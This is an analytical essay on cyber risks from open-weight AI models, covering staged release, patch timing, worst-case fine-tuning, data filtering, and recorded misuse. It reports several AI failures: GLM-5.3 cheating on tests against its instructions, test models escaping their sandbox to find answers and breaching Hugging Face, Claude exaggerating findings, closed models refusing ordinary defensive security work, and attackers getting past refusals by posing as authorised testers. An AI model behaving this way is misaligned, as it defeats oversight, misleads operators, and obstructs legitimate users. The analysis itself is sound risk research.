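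The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete attacks with several stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in separate tests, the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers. This is a reason to be careful with benchmark scores that nobody has checked for cheating, though a real attacker would have little reason to care whether the model cheated.

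The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking benchmarks into one index, on which GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, but the two organisations used different tests, so the estimates don't show that the gap had widened. Counted back from August, Epoch's estimate puts GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's researchers wrote in September that models with similar abilities had "now arrived".

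If Anthropic is right and the weights came out on schedule, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about 20 weeks. The organisations that joined in June had about 12, and anyone without access had to rely on other people's patches. If Epoch is right, the head start over open-weight models lasted somewhat longer.

### Months of lead and months of patching

In that time, defenders must find the flaw, check it, report it and write a patch, and then every organisation that uses the software must install the patch. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine. In the Kenna study, fixing half of the flaws took from about 22 days (Microsoft and Google) to about 900 days (Linux and SAP).

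A simple calculation shows how much these differences matter. If organisations install a patch at a steady rate and half have done so after $h$ days, the share still exposed $t$ days after the patch is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

If finding, checking and patching a flaw takes 60 days, a four-month lead leaves 60 days to install the patch, and a seven-month lead leaves 150.

| Time for half to install the patch | Still exposed after a four-month lead | Still exposed after a seven-month lead |
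|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 15% | 1% |
| 90 days | 63% | 31% |
| 900 days | 95% | 89% |

These percentages are illustrative, because real organisations don't install patches at a steady rate. Careful ones patch early and some never patch. But the table shows why a delay of a few months helps a great deal with a browser that updates itself and very little with a neglected server. If the weights came out after a two-week delay like Z.ai's, 64% of systems in even the fastest group would still be exposed, assuming the patch was ready on the first day.

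The head start that a staged release gives defenders may also be less useful for open-source software, because fixes are public before most users have installed them. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, which makes it harder to keep a flaw secret until users are safe (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). An attacker may not need a model that can find new flaws if an older one can work out the flaw from its fix.

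Without waiting for patches, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, turn off features it doesn't use and keep records that help it notice an intruder. Anthropic recommended these steps in May because they improve security even if a patch arrives late. They also work against human attackers and attacks that use closed models or stolen weights, so they are useful even if the forecast about open-weight models is wrong.

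### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

A developer can also use the time before release to decide whether to publish at all. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to this decision because they measure how the model behaves with its refusals in place. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

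For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained the model on tasks relevant to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what was available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

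This is a good way to estimate marginal risk, since it tests what a capable attacker could make of the model and compares that with existing alternatives. Because the test came before release, OpenAI could also have withheld the model if the result had been worse. But the company wanted to release the model, and it both chose the danger level and ran the tests. Attackers may also find better training methods or tools later, and by then nobody can reverse the release.

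Other developers could do the same. Z.ai's two weeks might have been long enough for a limited version of this test, and outsiders would have learned more about the risk from its results than from the scores on the model card.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Refusals are easy to remove because the underlying knowledge is still in the model. Researchers have therefore tried to produce models that lack it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models had much less knowledge of the subject than models trained on all the data, and did about as well on unrelated tests.

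The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. An attacker would therefore need both the right material and the ability to train on it at length. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

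Training two models is expensive for developers who want to give the full model to vetted researchers and a safer one to the public. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to get both from one training run. When the model learns from text labelled as dangerous, the method changes only a reserved portion of the weights. The developer can later set that portion to zero, which removes most of the knowledge stored there, and publish the rest.

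The method was tested on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much fine-tuning as it did with a common method that suppresses knowledge after training. The method also worked better than filtering when some labels were wrong, which is likely with billions of documents. Results from a model this small don't establish that the method would work on one with hundreds of billions of weights. Biology articles are also a much broader target than the details of a particular weapon.

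Both methods seem better suited to limiting biological risks than hacking risks. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without making a model worse at most jobs, but a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw also understands much of what an attacker needs. Filtering the original training data also would not have been enough to prevent GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, because it shares a base model with GLM-5.2 and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training. Z.ai could have left the security exercises out of that later training, but it wanted the model to find flaws for defenders.

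## What open-weight models have been used for

People have been able to download image models since 2022 and capable language models since early 2023. The clearest harm on record is sexual imagery made with the image models. Few cyberattacks using open-weight language models have been documented, and most of the best-documented attacks involving AI used closed models. Defenders have published little about their use of open weights, apart from one detailed account from Hugging Face in July 2026.

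### Sexual imagery

In September 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The forum's users relied mainly on Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI had helped publish in August 2022.

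AI-generated abuse videos came later. The IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it put 2,230 of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. These counts depend on where analysts look, and analysts can seldom tell which model made a particular file. But the IWF says offenders favour models they can run on their own computers, where no company sees what they make.

Attribution is more certain when police seize a computer. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of abuse images with Stable Diffusion, citing evidence from his devices. Investigators had a lead because Instagram reported messages he had sent to a teenage boy, and they might never have heard of him if he had kept the images to himself.

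Adults are victims too. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each made to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Civitai, the largest site hosting them, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made the variants harder to find but did not affect copies that people already had.

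Closed image models can do the same harm when their safeguards are weak. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the model built into the social network X, to undress others in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The company restricted the feature in January, after several governments threatened action.

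Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but many users stayed with version 1.5, and the company could not recall the copies they had downloaded. This is the strongest evidence that openness added to a recorded harm, and it supports the 2024 judgment by Kapoor and colleagues that the marginal risk from such imagery is high.

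### Cyberattacks linked to open-weight models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had e-mailed government officials a malicious program called LameHug, which Mandiant calls PROMPTSTEAL. The program used commands generated by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to collect documents and information about the victim's computer. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

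The model's name appears in the program's code, so its identity is not in doubt. Its contribution is less clear. The commands were ordinary ones that the attackers could have written into the program themselves, so the marginal risk was probably close to zero.

The second case is larger and less clear. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon thought the attacker had limited skill and had used commercial AI services to work at a scale that would normally take a larger team. Other researchers found the attacker's files on an exposed server and identified the models as DeepSeek and Claude.

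The security company Team Cymru then linked the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, a free program that connects a language model to more than 100 security tools. It saw the program running at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February. CyberStrikeAI has public source code but isn't a model, and its users choose which model to connect. DeepSeek publishes its weights and runs a paid service. Amazon described the models used in the campaign as commercial services, so the attacker probably used DeepSeek's paid service and did not need the weights.

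The best-known case involves the same confusion between open software and open weights. On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had attacked a government in Asia. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents compromised 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's government confirmed the next day that it had been the target and said the affected agencies had dealt with the attack, but it did not mention China (Al-Monitor, 2026).

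CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source AI models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which let a model use tools and work through long tasks. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* correctly describes them as agent projects. Hermes Agent shares its name with a family of open-weight models from the same developer, which may have added to the confusion.

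Dream did not identify the model. TechRadar points out that Dream also did not name a group or establish that a state directed the attack. Dream says the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised test. They would not have needed to do this with a copy whose refusals had been removed, so they may well have used a closed model or an unaltered open one.

Accounts also differ on how far the attack spread. Lagonsin writes that it moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but in the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned them for weaknesses. TechRadar found that Dream claims in its summary that the attackers installed backdoors, but says in its detailed account that a login check blocked one. Taiwan's confirmation makes the intrusion itself credible. The case is good evidence that agents can carry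 out much of an attack, but very weak evidence about open weights.

Hackers took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a consultant at GuidePoint Security who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals. Lawfare concludes that open-weight models speed up the work of expert attackers but can't yet run a whole campaign on request.

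### What attackers did with closed models

Attacks that used closed models are better documented. Anthropic described the table's first two cases in August and November 2025. Trend Micro investigated the intrusions in Mexico, and another security company, Gambit, identified the main model used in them as Claude. Lawfare summarises the last case from a report by OALABS Research.

| Date | Model | Attacker | Outcome | Source of the evidence |
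|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude | One criminal | Data theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations | Anthropic's monitoring |
| September 2025 | Claude | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 30 targets and a small number of break-ins | Anthropic's monitoring |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Claude | Unidentified | Six government bodies compromised | Leaked conversations with the model |
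| December 2025 or later | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | One hacker | At least 14 companies broken into | The hacker's working files |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign of September 2025, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, warned the targets and had a full record of the attackers' requests.

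If the attackers had used an open-weight model, neither Anthropic nor anyone else would have had that record, and nobody could have cut off their access. But in September 2025 they would also have had a worse model. AISI found that open-weight models released that year trailed closed ones by six to ten months at hacking. The attackers' choice of Claude may therefore be better evidence of which models were good enough than of how attackers weigh ability against privacy.

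### Hugging Face and other defensive uses

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. The team first sent the records to closed models through commercial services, which blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

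The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the company says it usually takes days. No attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise the result. But its account is first-hand and specific, and OpenAI (2026) also mentions that the team was using open-source models to investigate. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

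Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it when it published this account. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a combination of its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers to the test. The episode is therefore not a case of open-weight misuse, but it does show that a developer can lose control of a closed model without losing the weights.

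OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme beforehand, the refusals would probably not have been a problem. But it would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company during the investigation, which it avoided by running a model on its own machines.

The education company DeepLearning.AI similarly reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. The two teams' accounts fit Moussouris's complaint that Fable's stricter filters were obstructing ordinary security work, but they don't show how often closed models refuse defenders' requests.

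Evidence of flaws found and repaired with open models is limited. Z.ai, which has a public ledger of flaws, also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Lawfare says that vulnerability researchers, including Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl, are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even when closed ones are more capable. These accounts describe searching for and finding flaws, but users are safer only after someone repairs them. There is no running total of repairs for open models comparable to Anthropic's.

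Private use on sensitive data has a longer record outside security. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, Wiest and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 on local computers to extract facts from 500 patients' medical histories. The largest version identified every patient whose notes recorded liver cirrhosis and correctly ruled it out in 96% of the others. Because the study used a research dataset, it shows that a hospital could do this without sending records to an outside company, but not how many hospitals do.

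### Saxe's two claims

Soon after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked at Meta, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging had kept attackers from making more use of AI. An attacker might open fake accounts and trick a closed model into helping, but the developer kept a record that would expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets if anyone later discovered the attack.

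Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed this obstacle, because it was the first widely used open-weight model that could carry out long tasks by itself. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

A Russian propaganda network that researchers call CopyCop at first used OpenAI's models to rewrite news stories. Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that the network had switched to running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers and had set up at least 200 new websites that year. The model was weaker than the best closed models, but rewriting news does not require the best model, and no provider could ban the network from using Llama 3.

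The hacking cases fit less well with Saxe's claim that logging limited attackers' use of AI. Every attacker in the table used a closed model despite the logging, as did the one who attacked the FortiGate firewalls. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and found that one ran on the open-weight model Mixtral and the other on Grok, through its developer's service. The claim allows for some attackers accepting the risk, but the record isn't enough to separate the effect of logging from the simpler explanation that open models weren't good enough until mid-2026.

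Saxe's second claim, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), is that defenders still gain from wide access. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack and can check it before release. He adds that a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so defenders have more to gain from a new tool. He would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring.

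Saxe also wants American developers to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would give attackers more capabilities that nobody can monitor, but he thinks it is more dangerous that companies in democracies might come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. His argument is about who supplies the world's software, and someone could accept it while doubting that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

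Saxe's two claims are harder to reconcile than he suggests. As evidence that wide access is safe, he notes that AI has been available for several years and "the sky has not fallen". But if logging restrained attackers, the absence of disaster before June 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen once they can avoid being logged.

The advantages Saxe lists for defenders are also only potential. Glasswing's participants had a better model, early access and Anthropic's money, but they still found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could repair them. Saxe's recommendations include fixing weak logins, outdated software and exposed administration pages, which most organisations could have done years ago. A model can make this work cheaper, but organisations still have to decide to do it.

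### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. They conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, and add that the same ability can help defenders. They largely agree about the risk from malicious actors with Saxe, who had warned three months earlier about private use of a weaker model. Saxe emphasises the need for defenders to adopt AI faster, while they emphasise Z.ai's weak safeguards.

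According to *GLM-5.3*, a summary by the web-hosting company Donweb, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On their first try, the researchers removed most of the model's refusals for about $4,400 in computing, with almost no loss of ability. An attacker did not need to spend that, because other people had published altered copies within days of the release.

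The researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for new flaws. In one day, with less than an hour of a person's attention, it found several in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maker, so the experiment was a defensive use of GLM-5.3 as well as a demonstration of the danger, and the outcome depended on who ran it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a similar result against Firefox with about $1,000 of computing.

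All of this evidence concerns what attackers could do. The safeguard tests are even less direct evidence of real harm, because the simulation ran no code and so measured only whether the model would comply with requests. But the most important finding here, that people can cheaply remove the refusals from downloaded weights, agrees with years of other research.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, thought the alarm was exaggerated. In early October he wrote that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, and that most documented attacks had used closed models. He also argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk.

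By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes what people had started calling "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab, followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He still largely held his earlier view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

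A rush of disclosures or a large theft doesn't show which model was involved, if any. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, and thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before they had language models. Attributing the October events to GLM-5.3 requires evidence from the attacks themselves. But those events also make it harder to argue that the absence of reports meant nothing was happening.

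### Why the record is hard to read

Developers of closed models can see misuse on their own services, but often nobody can monitor how open-weight models are used. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and open-weight models in another 100. Developers notice and publish 20 of the attacks with closed models, and investigators identify the model in two of the attacks with open-weight models. The public record then shows ten times as many attacks with closed models, although attackers used both equally.

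The FortiGate attacker's server, the leaked conversations from Mexico and the files that OALABS obtained avoid this problem because they came from the attackers' side, where an open-weight model would have been just as visible. All three showed the use of closed models, and only the first also pointed to an open-weight model. This suggests that attackers did prefer closed models in early 2026. But three cases are very few, and all involved attackers careless enough to expose their files. More careful attackers may be more likely to run a model privately.

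The companies that report misuse choose what to publish. In its reports, Anthropic warns of a real danger and also advertises its monitoring. Security companies gain attention by finding the first attack of a new kind, which can lead them to announce one too early. In August 2025, ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study, so it does not count as an attack.

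Defensive use goes unreported for more ordinary reasons. A company that finds a flaw in its own software with a private model will usually just fix it and has little reason to name the model or even mention the flaw. Hugging Face published its account after a break-in that it had to disclose anyway.

Capable open models are also very recent. The last three models in the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) came out between June and August 2026. Anthropic took about two months to publish its report on the 2025 espionage campaign, even though it had the attackers' requests on its own servers. If an attacker used a private copy of GLM-5.3, investigators would have to start from the victim's computers and might never learn which model it was. The lack of confirmed cases by early October is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Annual surveys such as Mandiant's will not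 cover the break-ins of autumn 2026 until 2027.
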